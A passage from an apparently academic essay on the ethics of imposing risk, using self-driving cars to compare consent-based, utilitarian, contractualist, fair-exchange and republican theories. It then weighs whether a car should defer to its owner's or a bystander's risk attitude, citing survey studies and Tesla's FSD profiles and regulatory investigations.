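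A person can take a risk without agreeing to it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked risks theft but doesn't consent to it, and someone who steps into the street has not necessarily agreed to the traffic there. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes a weaker requirement than consent, proposed by Aaron James. People have an interest in avoiding risks outside their control, and others can respect that interest by giving them a suitable opportunity to control their exposure. A town that kept one route to school free of experimental cars would meet this requirement better than a town that didn't.

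Other theorists ask what people would agree to if someone could ask them. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, thought they would agree to a *risk pool*, in which each member may impose normal risks of death on the others in pursuing ordinary ends and lets them do the same. Everyone gives up a little safety and gains the freedom to drive, which most people would think worthwhile.

Whether imaginary people would accept a risk depends on the attitudes to risk we give them. If death counts as a loss of one million, a risk-neutral person treats a one-in-a-million risk of death as a loss of 1, so she would join a scheme that exposed her to that risk and brought her a benefit of 1.5. Someone who squares her probability of survival, like the most cautious of the five drivers behind the cyclist, would treat the same risk as a loss of about 2, because 0.999999² is about 0.999998, and she would stay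 out. Buchak would presumably call both people reasonable. We therefore can't use hypothetical consent to decide whether the scheme is permissible until we choose which of them to imagine.

### Adding up gains and losses

Maximising expected benefit, which applies utilitarianism to risk, avoids paralysis. On this view, an act is permissible if no alternative has a better balance of expected gains over expected losses, counting everybody equally. The commuter may drive and the ambulance may speed, but the roulette player may not play, because his amusement is far outweighed by a one-in-six chance of death. The taxi fleet, which imposes an expected loss of ten million units, may run if its beneficiaries gain more than that in total and no alternative would do better.

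The total does not depend on who benefits and who is harmed. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the theory makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some advantage and imposing the same risk on another person for the same purpose. If twenty million people enjoyed watching a broadcast of the roulette, their pleasure might outweigh the danger. A defender can reply that permitting such broadcasts would frighten everyone in the society, and Nozick himself treats general fear as a reason for prohibition. But the housemate would have a complaint even if nobody worried.

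Some versions of the theory add Buchak's rule of caution for choices that affect other people. According to *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Andreas Mogensen has objected that the rule fits badly with the theory. Buchak argues for caution by asking what a chooser could justify to each person affected, whereas a utilitarian asks only about total welfare.

### Ten million pedestrians

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* centers on whether an act can be justified to each person. An act is wrong if every set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and contractualists compare the objections one at a time without adding them up. The housemate's complaint against the roulette therefore stands, however large the audience. Rahul Kumar uses the theory to argue that a drunk driver who misses everyone still wrongs a pedestrian, because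 she is entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits. James Lenman emphasizes precautions, arguing that someone who takes reasonable care can still claim to be acting with each exposed person's safety in mind.

The strength of a pedestrian's complaint against the taxi fleet is much less clear. Judged ex ante, by her prospects beforehand, her complaint has a strength of only 1, because she has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million. Judged ex post, by what happens, the strongest complaint will come from somebody who dies. Ten people die on average. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000, and there is a 96% chance that between 4 and 16 people die. Somebody will therefore almost certainly have a complaint with a strength of one million.

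The passengers can complain too if the authorities ban the fleet. The table compares three fleets that impose the same risk on the ten million pedestrians but bring different gains to their passengers.

| Gains to passengers | Maximising expected benefit | Contractualism, ex ante | Contractualism, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million gain 2 each (total 40 million) | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
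| 1,000 gain 2 each (total 2,000) | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| 20 million gain 0.9 each (total 18 million) | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

The result in the second row is hard to accept. The ex ante reading permits the fleet even though ten people die for the convenience of a thousand, because each passenger would lose 2 from a ban while each pedestrian loses only 1 from the fleet. The ex post reading forbids all three fleets, and would do so even if they served a billion people.

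Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between these readings as a dilemma. If contractualists admit ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only prospects, it is unclear how their theory differs from adding up costs and benefits. James prefers to consider prospects. The lower two rows of the table show that this approach and adding up costs and benefits can give different results. They give the same result when everybody is in the same position, because whatever gives each person the best prospects then also gives the best expected total.

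Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, uses a case of this sort. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Parents thinking only of their own child might well choose the second, although about a thousand children will die, and Frick thinks it is permissible for a government to choose it too. On the ex post reading, this is impermissible because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But every child here gets both the risk and the benefit. In the taxi fleet case, pedestrians bear the risk and passengers get the benefit, which makes the ex ante view less attractive.

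A problem for the ex post view is that its verdict can depend on how many trips are considered together. If the fleet makes a billion trips a year and kills about ten people, each trip has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing somebody. A single trip almost certainly produces no victim, so it seems permissible. Somebody thinking about one trip could therefore judge the driving permissible while an operator thinking about the whole fleet judges it impermissible. Thoma puts this difference of perspective at the centre of the moral proxy problem.

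The ex ante view depends too much on what the operator happens to know. Suppose the taxis' sensors cannot detect one rare make of wheelchair, and the ten people who use it are certain to die. If the operator knows their names, each has a complaint with a strength of one million, and the fleet may not run. If the operator has never checked, all ten million pedestrians appear to face the same tiny risk, and the fleet may run. The view therefore gives the operator a reason not to check. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also objects that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity.

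Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a repair that discounts complaints only for objective risk (real chance in the world), never for ignorance. Not knowing the names of the wheelchair users would then be no excuse. But nobody can say how much of the danger in traffic is real chance. If the course of every accident is already settled, the objective risk to each person is either zero or one, and the repaired view gives the same answers as the ex post view.

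Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit terrible lotteries. Doctors might choose ten of the ten million residents by lot for fatal experiments that benefit everyone. Before the draw, each resident's risk is one in a million. Frick answers that when people carry out a policy in steps, they must be able to justify each step to everyone when they take it. Once the doctors have drawn a name, they must justify the experiment to a person who faces certain death.

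This answer is stricter for self-driving cars than it first looks. A policy of close passing may add very little to the average resident's yearly risk, but that risk comes from particular passes. When the car passes the cyclist on the narrow road, she bears most of the danger. By Frick's test, somebody must be able to justify the pass at the level of risk she faces on that road, even if the policy was a good bet for her at the start of the year.

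Risks with equal expected losses can also differ in other ways. A second fleet might never hit anyone unless a software fault occurred, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would kill all ten million pedestrians. Each pedestrian's risk is the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is still ten, but almost certainly no one will die. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that contractualists should not treat cases alike just because these figures match, since they have to justify themselves to actual people and it may be uncertain whether anyone will become a victim. On that reasoning, the second fleet could be easier to justify than the first, though many people would find it more frightening.

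Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism fails to show that victims should get reasonable compensation, and some arithmetic suggests how this can happen. A promise to pay £1 million to the family of each person killed is worth about £1 to each pedestrian beforehand. Funding the ten payments would cost each of a million passengers £10. Judged by these prospects, each passenger's complaint about paying is ten times as strong as each pedestrian's complaint about going without compensation.

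Suikkanen's own solution is to count both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under. This explains why the dead have a special claim and why the living may also complain, but we still have to weigh their claims against each other. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that ex ante contractualism may never fit all our moral intuitions, but that it identifies something any ethics of risk has to consider. The taxi example supports this conclusion.

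### Fair exchange, and people who never ride

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, argues that a person has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override this right if the risk comes from a fair social system in which people take risks and she herself benefits from that system. Two commuters on the same road are the easiest case, since each endangers the other and both get to work. The idea resembles Fried's pool, but Hansson's test is whether the system actually benefits her, not whether she would agree to it.

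Suppose two million of the ten million pedestrians never use the taxis, because they are too young, can't afford the fare or don't want to. Whether the fleet works to their advantage depends on whether it replaces human drivers or adds to the existing traffic. Suppose human drivers gave each pedestrian a three-in-a-million chance of death before the taxis arrived. If the taxis replace those drivers, the two million are safer than before. If the taxis add to the traffic, the risk rises to four in a million. The non-riders then get nothing in return for the increase, so by Hansson's test it wrongs them, however much the other eight million gain.

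An operator might answer that the relevant system is road transport as a whole, which brings non-riders food deliveries and ambulances. But almost anyone benefits from a system if its defender defines it broadly enough. Nozick met the same difficulty when he tried to protect normal activities from prohibition. He thought that people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive should compensate him for the disadvantage, but that nobody owes compensation for stopping Russian roulette. Yet roulette could also be described as a dangerous way of "having fun", which everybody does. For the taxis, the narrower description seems fairer because the town could keep its ambulances without them.

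Nozick objects to Fried's risk pool because a child who dies has had no benefit comparable to what the adults got from endangering her. He doesn't think it helps much that those adults faced the same risks when they were young, or that surviving children will one day impose them on others. Self-driving taxis also weaken the case for the pool, because a pedestrian hardly endangers a taxi passenger, whereas two drivers endanger each other. For the arrangement to be fair to the pedestrian, she has to benefit in some other way, such as through safer streets or money.

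### At somebody else's discretion

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One man, whose ten-year-old son had narrowly escaped one of the cars, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife added that nobody had asked them if they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm think existing theories of risk miss part of this complaint, and turn to the republican tradition in political philosophy. For republicans such as Philip Pettit, a person is *dominated* when somebody else can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, so a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes.

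According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, the companies had moved their tests to Arizona to escape stricter safety rules elsewhere, and no procedure required anyone to consult the people who lived there. The residents' safety depended on decisions they could not control or easily contest. They could stay indoors, but that is a large sacrifice to make to avoid somebody else's experiment. Maheshwari and Nyholm favour remedies such as giving exposed people a part in the decision and setting up institutions that can check whoever imposes the risk.

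On this account, a low accident rate only partly justifies putting pedestrians at risk. The operator of the ten-million-pedestrian fleet could send out an update tonight that doubles the risk, and if no regulator can stop it, the pedestrians depend on the operator's goodwill. The account also gives the cyclist a distinct complaint against a car that learns from its owner, because the room she gets depends on how patient a stranger has been over the past few months, and she has no say in it. Douglas and colleagues generalise the idea to AI systems, such as self-driving taxis, holding that people who make decisions about a system have responsibilities to those who depend on the decisions but have no power to make them.

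Critics can object that this condemns too much, because everyone on a road depends on the choices of strangers. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that ordinary driving may contain an element of domination. They count that domination as a reason against driving, though one that the benefits often outweigh, and they think the benefits in Chandler did not outweigh it. The reply is sensible, but it relies heavily on weighing benefits, which the republican account cannot do without another theory. Maheshwari and Nyholm also accept that endangering a small child or a dog may be wrong for other reasons, since Pettit's idea of freedom applies to adults.

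Giving people a say does not settle how much risk is too much, either. A town might vote to admit a dangerous fleet after a fair and open debate, but the residents who voted against it would face the same danger as if there had been no vote.

### Whose attitude to risk each theory counts

None of these theories gives weight to a person's risk attitude just because she is the one imposing the risk. A driver's boldness may explain why she drove as she did, but under these theories the justification depends on the benefits, on what others would accept or on who controls the decision.

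Accounts of permissible risk differ in how they treat the attitudes of the people exposed. McCarthy's measure of expected harm gives a timid pedestrian and a fearless one equally strong rights. A project at Stockholm University would make the strength of a person's right depend on how much she values what it protects, and would use her attitude to risk as evidence of how much she values it. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) lets people's risk attitudes affect the complaints they can make. It responds to Simon Blessenohl's argument that someone choosing for people with different risk attitudes may have to pick either an act that everyone likes less than an alternative or an act that is certain to turn out worse than an alternative.

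| Theory | Whose risk attitude matters? |
|---|---|
| Right against high risks | Nobody's; the threshold is the same for everyone |
| Right that enough good can override | Nobody's for McCarthy; the exposed person's in the Stockholm proposal |
| Compensation for everyone exposed | The exposed person's, through the price she would accept |
| Actual consent | The exposed person's, however unusual |
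| Hypothetical consent | Whichever attitude the theorist gives to the imagined person |
| Maximising expected benefit | Nobody's in the standard version; Buchak's rule adds a cautious default |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Possibly each exposed person's, if it affects how strong her complaint is |
| Contractualism, ex post | Mostly nobody's; the complaint depends on the harm she suffers |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Unsettled; it depends on how one measures the exposed person's advantage |
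| Republican account | Nobody's directly; exposed people can bring in their own by taking part in the decision |

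## The principal's attitude: deference and personal settings

Thoma notes that much of the writing on machines in ethical dilemmas assumes they should act on behalf of the individual user. On that view, the car behind the cyclist should treat risk as its owner does.

### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of the relationship between an AI agent and its user. On the *proxy model*, the agent represents the user and should take the risks the user would, much as an executor carries out a dead person's wishes. On the *tool model*, the agent is a product for getting good results, and its developers either choose its attitude to risk or offer users a short menu, as investment firms do. One firm's conservative portfolio holds 30% in shares and would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. Its aggressive portfolio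 holds 80% in shares and would have produced about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can pick either, but the firm doesn't offer a portfolio made up entirely of shares.

Which model fits depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a bet that could lose everything, and she ends up slightly richer than she would have been with safe investments. If her caution was just a strategy for getting money, she lost nothing she valued, but if she also cared about not having her savings gambled, she did lose something, even though the bet paid off. People who find the second description more natural will tend to prefer the proxy model.

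That is a good reason to respect a client's caution about her own money, but a much weaker reason to follow a car owner's boldness near a cyclist, because the cyclist shares the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept limits of this kind, and think it would be unacceptable to match a self-driving system to the habits of someone who drives 30 mph over the limit and cuts across lanes of traffic. The designs they list range from "pure deference", where the system tries to predict what the user would do, to a single risk profile fixed by the developer. One step from pure deference is "deference with guardrails", where the system learns the user's attitude but will not adopt an unreasonable one.

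### Responsibility, neutrality and paternalism

Thoma sets out an argument for deference based on responsibility. Suppose that when a machine hurts somebody, only its user can plausibly be held responsible. It seems unfair to blame her for a choice she had no control over and would not have made, so the machine should choose as she would.

Thoma points out that the first premise is doubtful. Clatterbuck and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, link responsibility to supervision. If a child robs a bank with a gun while an adult directs the robbery and stands ready to step in, most of the blame belongs to the adult. They apply this to two crashes in 2016. A Tesla driving itself hit a truck, and if the person inside had been told to supervise, it could make sense to hold that person accountable. A Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. If its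 passenger could not supervise, and Google's engineers monitored and updated the car, Google was at least partly responsible. In cases like the second, the argument from responsibility would favour the company's attitude over the passenger's.

Being responsible doesn't by itself entitle the user to take whatever risks she likes. Someone who will have to pay for a broken window has a reason to want a say in where the children play football, but being willing to pay doesn't entitle her to break the window. Automation may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* reports five studies in which participants found harm to a pedestrian more permissible when a self-driving car made the decision than when they made it themselves in a regular car. They attributed part of the responsibility to the car. If the same happens with personal settings, an owner who would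 never squeeze past a cyclist when driving herself might be comfortable letting her car do it.

A second argument appeals to *liberal neutrality*, the idea that governments and powerful companies should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. One way to stay neutral is to let each person make her own decisions, and personal settings would do this for machines. Thoma finds this promising because people do reasonably disagree about risk. Separate choices work well for religion or diet, since one person's choice leaves her neighbour free to make a different one. But the owner and the cyclist can't each choose how closely the car passes. The cyclist's attitude to risk may also be reasonable, so a rule that always follows the owner's isn't neutral between them. Thoma mentions another way to be neutral, which is to look for principles that everyone could endorse.

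Defenders of personal settings also say that imposing a setting on everyone would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice lay within her legitimate sphere. The charge therefore assumes that the decision belongs to the user, which is the point in dispute. The usual definition of paternalism, which Clatterbuck and colleagues take from Gerald Dworkin, suggests a further reply. You act paternalistically when you interfere with someone's autonomy, without her consent, because you believe it will benefit her. A rule that makes the car wait behind the cyclist is meant to benefit the cyclist, so it doesn't fit this definition. The charge does have some force where nobody else is in danger, since a rule that stopped the owner from taking an icy road by herself would be paternalistic.

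### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a personal setting for cars, a knob with three positions that applies when a crash is unavoidable and somebody will die. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passenger to save other people. In the egoistic position, it sacrifices other people to save its passenger. In the impartial position, it minimises the number of deaths. If the passenger is safe either way, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

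Part of the knob's attraction is legal. A driver who hits pedestrians to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence that usually requires a serious danger the accused didn't cause. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the software was never in danger, so it is doubtful that he could use that defence. With a knob, the passenger chooses to protect her own life, and she may be able to plead necessity as a driver could. She might still have to pay damages, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for the egoistic setting.

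Real crashes are uncertain, so they also describe a continuous version. Let x be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on the other person's. If swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the other person, the car swerves when

x × P(passenger dies if the car swerves) < (1 − x) × P(other person dies if it goes straight).

The table applies this rule to their examples.

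| Weight on the passenger, x | Passenger's risk from swerving | Other person's risk from going straight | Weighted risks | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 against 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 against 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 against 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 against 0.05 | Goes straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 against 0.01 | Goes straight |

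In the last row, the car kills somebody for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this. Although they propose giving users control of the setting, they think legislators or courts will have to decide how selfish it may be, and that a manufacturer who makes an illegal setting available should be liable along with the user.

The knob also sets how much a stranger's life counts compared with the user's own, rather than her attitude to risk. The rule multiplies each weight by the plain probability, so the car is risk neutral at every setting. The careless driver on the residential street, who counted other people's losses at 0.3 of their proper weight, would set her knob to about 0.77, since (1 − x)/x is then about 0.3. At 0.95, a stranger counts for about a twentieth as much as the passenger. Many people think a person may favour herself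 to some extent when her life is at stake, and they disagree about how far. But an argument from reasonable disagreement about *risk* doesn't support letting users set how much other people count.

Thoma thinks those who want personal ethics settings should want personal risk settings too. One of her cases shows what a risk setting would do. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance it will kill that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. A risk-neutral car changes lanes, because the expected number of deaths is 0.002 instead of 0.003. Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and she considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

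The ethical knob would make no difference here, but a risk setting would determine who is put in danger. Neither choice is selfish, so this is the most defensible form of deference. But it is hard to see why the decision should depend on the owner's attitude to risk, since she is in no danger herself.

### When every driver chooses for herself

Gogoll and Müller argue that drivers themselves would be better off without personal settings. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents their example. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the seats. The cars meet in a situation where the people in one car must die. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, assuming chance decides which car survives. Each person's risk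 of dying is therefore a third if the cars minimise deaths and a half if they protect their occupants.

Johanna, the driver in the example, would still be safer with the selfish setting. Suppose chance decides the outcome whenever neither car gives way, and any car carrying Johanna follows her setting. Her risk of death is then as follows.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
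|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If everybody else minimises deaths, Johanna is safe whenever she has a companion, because the other car gives way. When she is alone, which happens a third of the time, a selfish setting turns certain death into an even chance. It does the same if the others are selfish. So she does better with the selfish setting whatever the others choose, and the same is true for them. If they all choose it, each faces a one-in-two risk of death, compared with one in three if everyone had to use the setting that minimises deaths. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that everyone has an interest in making that setting mandatory.

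The argument works better against selfish settings than against risk settings. In Thoma's lane-changing case, the outcomes and probabilities don't depend on how other people set their cars, so a cautious owner gains nothing from an agreement in which everyone gives up caution. Any case for overriding her must rest on something else, such as the total number of deaths across a fleet.

It also protects bystanders less than it seems to. Everyone in the example travels by car, so everyone who imposes a risk also faces one. A pedestrian who never uses a car has no setting to give up in exchange for the drivers' restraint. If selfish settings only moved danger from people in cars to pedestrians, drivers might all be content with them, and there would be no dilemma for a mandatory setting to solve. The pedestrian would then need a moral argument, because the drivers would have no self-interested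 reason to protect her.

### What people would buy

Gogoll and Müller assume that people will choose selfish settings if they can. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan tested this assumption in 2015 with six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, and published the results in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the study with explanatory notes.

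| Participants | What they considered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought this more moral than killing the ten |
| 451 | The same sacrifice to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | Buying a car they might ride in with a relative | Median likelihood 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
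| 267 | Dividing 100 points among crash rules | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 376 | Enforcing the sacrifice by law | Average support below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood 21 with regulation, 59 without |

Participants admired cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save ten people and wanted others to have them, but they were less keen to buy one themselves. This matches Johanna's incentives. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might put off so many buyers that the delay in adopting safer cars would cause more deaths than the law prevented.

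Later studies give mixed results. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, cite a survey of 580 people in China who would pay more for a car that protected its occupants. Their own surveys, of 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, found a smaller gap between what people thought cars should do and which car they would choose. In Britain, 55% thought all cars should save the greatest number, and 46% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, 55% thought all cars should save pedestrians, and 57% would choose that car. Switching from a car that saves the most people to one that saves pedestrians had the same effect on people's choices as a £10,700 price rise in Britain and a £4,180 price cut in Japan.

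These preferences changed easily. When British participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share choosing a car that saved its occupants rose from 23% to 57%. When the relative was often a pedestrian, half chose the car that saved pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, think the original gap arose because participants saw the crash from only some of the relevant points of view. In their experiments, the gap disappeared when buyers considered that they could be either passengers or pedestrians. Answers this changeable are weak evidence of principals' settled values. The outcomes of the crashes in the 2016 study were also certain, so the answers show how much people favoured themselves but little about their attitudes to risk.

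Takaguchi and colleagues use their results to defend personal settings. About 77% of the British participants were likely to buy a driverless car under at least one of the three rules on offer, but only 47% would buy one if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, 79% were likely to buy one under at least one rule, but 60% would if every car had to save pedestrians. This suggests that more people would buy driverless cars if they could choose the setting, although participants did not consider how they would feel about sharing the road with cars on other settings.

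If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, extra sales could matter more than the settings. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some town, and driverless cars would kill a tenth as many. With a mandatory setting, half the drivers switch, and deaths fall to 50 + 5 = 55. With free choice, three quarters switch, and deaths fall to 25 + 7.5 = 32.5. Even if selfish settings doubled the deaths from driverless cars, the total would be 40. This is a serious argument for giving buyers what they want, but it relies on hypothetical purchases and invented death rates. It also makes the owner's attitude matter only because it affects sales, so it would no longer apply once everybody had switched.

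*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for having no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. Designers might be able to avoid deciding in advance who dies in a rare crash, but they can't avoid such decisions about everyday driving, because a car that passes a cyclist has to leave a specific amount of room.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Drivers can already choose settings that govern this everyday behaviour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Early versions had an optional "rolling stop" feature, which let the car creep through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, Tesla recalled nearly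 54,000 cars and turned the feature off with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and the owners who enabled the feature presumably wanted their cars to do the same. But the law required a full stop whatever the owners preferred, so the manufacturer had to remove the option in the recall. This is roughly what Contissa and colleagues would expect.

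In October 2025, Tesla introduced a speed profile called "Mad Max". According to its release notes, it would drive faster and change lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile. Shepardson reported for Reuters that some drivers on social media had said it could exceed speed limits. Tesla had reposted a message that described the car weaving through traffic and added, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

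Nyholm's account of responsibility supports that statement up to a point, since the driver supervises the car. But the statement makes her answerable for speeding without giving her any right to choose it. The Mad Max profile is also much closer to the tool model than to the proxy model. A driver who picks it shows that she wants to arrive sooner. Tesla's engineers decide how small a gap in front of a motorcyclist the car will enter, and she may find out only when the car is already moving into one. The car's driving therefore reflects both her attitude to risk and Tesla's.

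A menu like this respects users' choices only if they know how each option performs. Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to publish each system's track record. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA in a letter based on a Reuters investigation that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The office warned that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. A driver who picks a bold profile because she overestimates its safety may not be willing to accept much risk.

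It is unclear whether any profile has caused crashes. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 that covers about 2.88 million vehicles. Shepardson writes that it began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car ran a red light and then crashed. NHTSA had these reports before Tesla released Mad Max, so they can't be evidence about that profile. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, describes an assessment of how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. A car could do all of that perfectly and still leave very short gaps because its driver prefers them.

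In March 2026, Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that this investigation was still running. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility and not into speed profiles, had just moved to an engineering analysis. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) describes this step as necessary before a recall.

Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla had reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems for July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal. In one, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle, killing both people on it and a passenger in the car. For each fatal crash, Tesla withheld its account and the software version, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a driver's settings played a part. The monthly total depends on how many people use the systems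 and how far they drive, so a record number of crashes doesn't show that the cars have become more dangerous.

In a robotaxi, the passenger chooses the destination and the operator determines how the car drives. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarises a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis. The agency began to evaluate it on 9 October 2026. The petitioner alleges that the cars break the speed limit in school zones and supplied three video links. The agency listed no crashes and had not decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, NHTSA can't answer as it did about Mad Max, because no driver chose the speed. At the same speed, a car would be equally dangerous to a child crossing the road whether the speed came from an owner's Mad Max setting or an operator's software.

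### Where the principal's attitude can govern

The case for deference is strong when the principal alone bears the risk. An assistant that books flights or invests savings should normally follow its user's attitude to risk, and so should a car on an empty mountain road with only its owner inside. Overriding the owner there would be paternalistic. But driving rarely endangers only one person, and a user's savings may also have to support her children.

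She may also choose to be more careful of other people than the rules require. If she wants her car to wait longer behind cyclists, she bears most of the inconvenience herself. The altruistic position on the ethical knob goes much further, and it raises a problem when she has passengers. A young daughter in the back seat hasn't agreed to die for a pedestrian, and is as much a bystander to her mother's choice as anyone on the pavement.

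For other risks to third parties, the principal can still choose, but only within limits that somebody else has set. Suppose the law requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and a car lets its owner choose any gap from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. If a cyclist couldn't reasonably object to 1.5 metres, she has no grievance against an owner who chooses it. If 1.5 metres is too close, the limit is wrong, and the owner's sincere preference for a short gap doesn't make it safe. Drivers in a hurry will tend to choose the smallest gap, as Johanna would choose the setting that suited her best. Whoever sets the limit should therefore ask whether it would still be acceptable if every car passed at the minimum distance.

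## The bystander's own attitude

If an owner's boldness doesn't justify endangering a cyclist, perhaps the car should follow the cyclist's attitude to risk, since she is the one who may get hurt. But in many cases her attitude makes no difference to what she would choose. Suppose a pass gives her a probability p of suffering a harm of size h, and no benefit. She ends up with either 0 or −h, and the risk-weighted formula values her prospect at

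−h + r(1 − p) × h = −h × (1 − r(1 − p)).

The function r never exceeds 1, so this value can't rise above zero, which is what she gets if the car waits. With a 10% chance of a harm of 80, the pass is worth −8 to a risk-neutral cyclist, −15.2 to a cautious one who squares her probabilities, and about −4.1 to a risk-inclined one with r(p) = √p. All three want the car to wait. Even the most risk-inclined cyclist possible, who ignores the bad outcome, would only be indifferent. A rule of doing what the bystander would choose would therefore forbid almost every risk that brings her no benefit, and the problem of paralysis would return.

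A bystander's attitude to risk can change which option she prefers when every option endangers her. Suppose a car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. If it brakes in a straight line, it will certainly knock her down, a harm of 10. If it steers round her, it has a 90% chance of missing her and a 10% chance of hitting her at speed, a harm of 80. These are the numbers from the example of the drivers behind the cyclist, but here both harms fall on the same person. A risk-neutral pedestrian would want the car to steer, and a cautious one would want it to brake.

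Attitude also matters when the bystander shares the benefit. Suppose she would receive a guaranteed gain for accepting a 10% chance of losing 80. The risk-inclined person would accept for any gain above about 4.1, the risk-neutral person for any gain above 8, and the cautious person only for a gain above 15.2. A resident whose street gets a faster ambulance service may be in this position, unlike the cyclist on the narrow road.

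### Three views on choosing for another person

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, asks how someone should choose for another person when several attitudes to risk are rational. In her main example, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble costs 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but a cautious patient might reasonably prefer the certain loss. Thoma assumes that whoever decides for the patient knows her attitude and agrees with her about the probabilities and the value of each year. She then distinguishes three views:

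- On the *permissive* view, the decision-maker may use any rational attitude, including their own.
- On the *required* view, the decision-maker must use one particular attitude, whatever they or the patient would prefer. It might be risk neutrality, or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.
- On the *deferential* view, the decision-maker should use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

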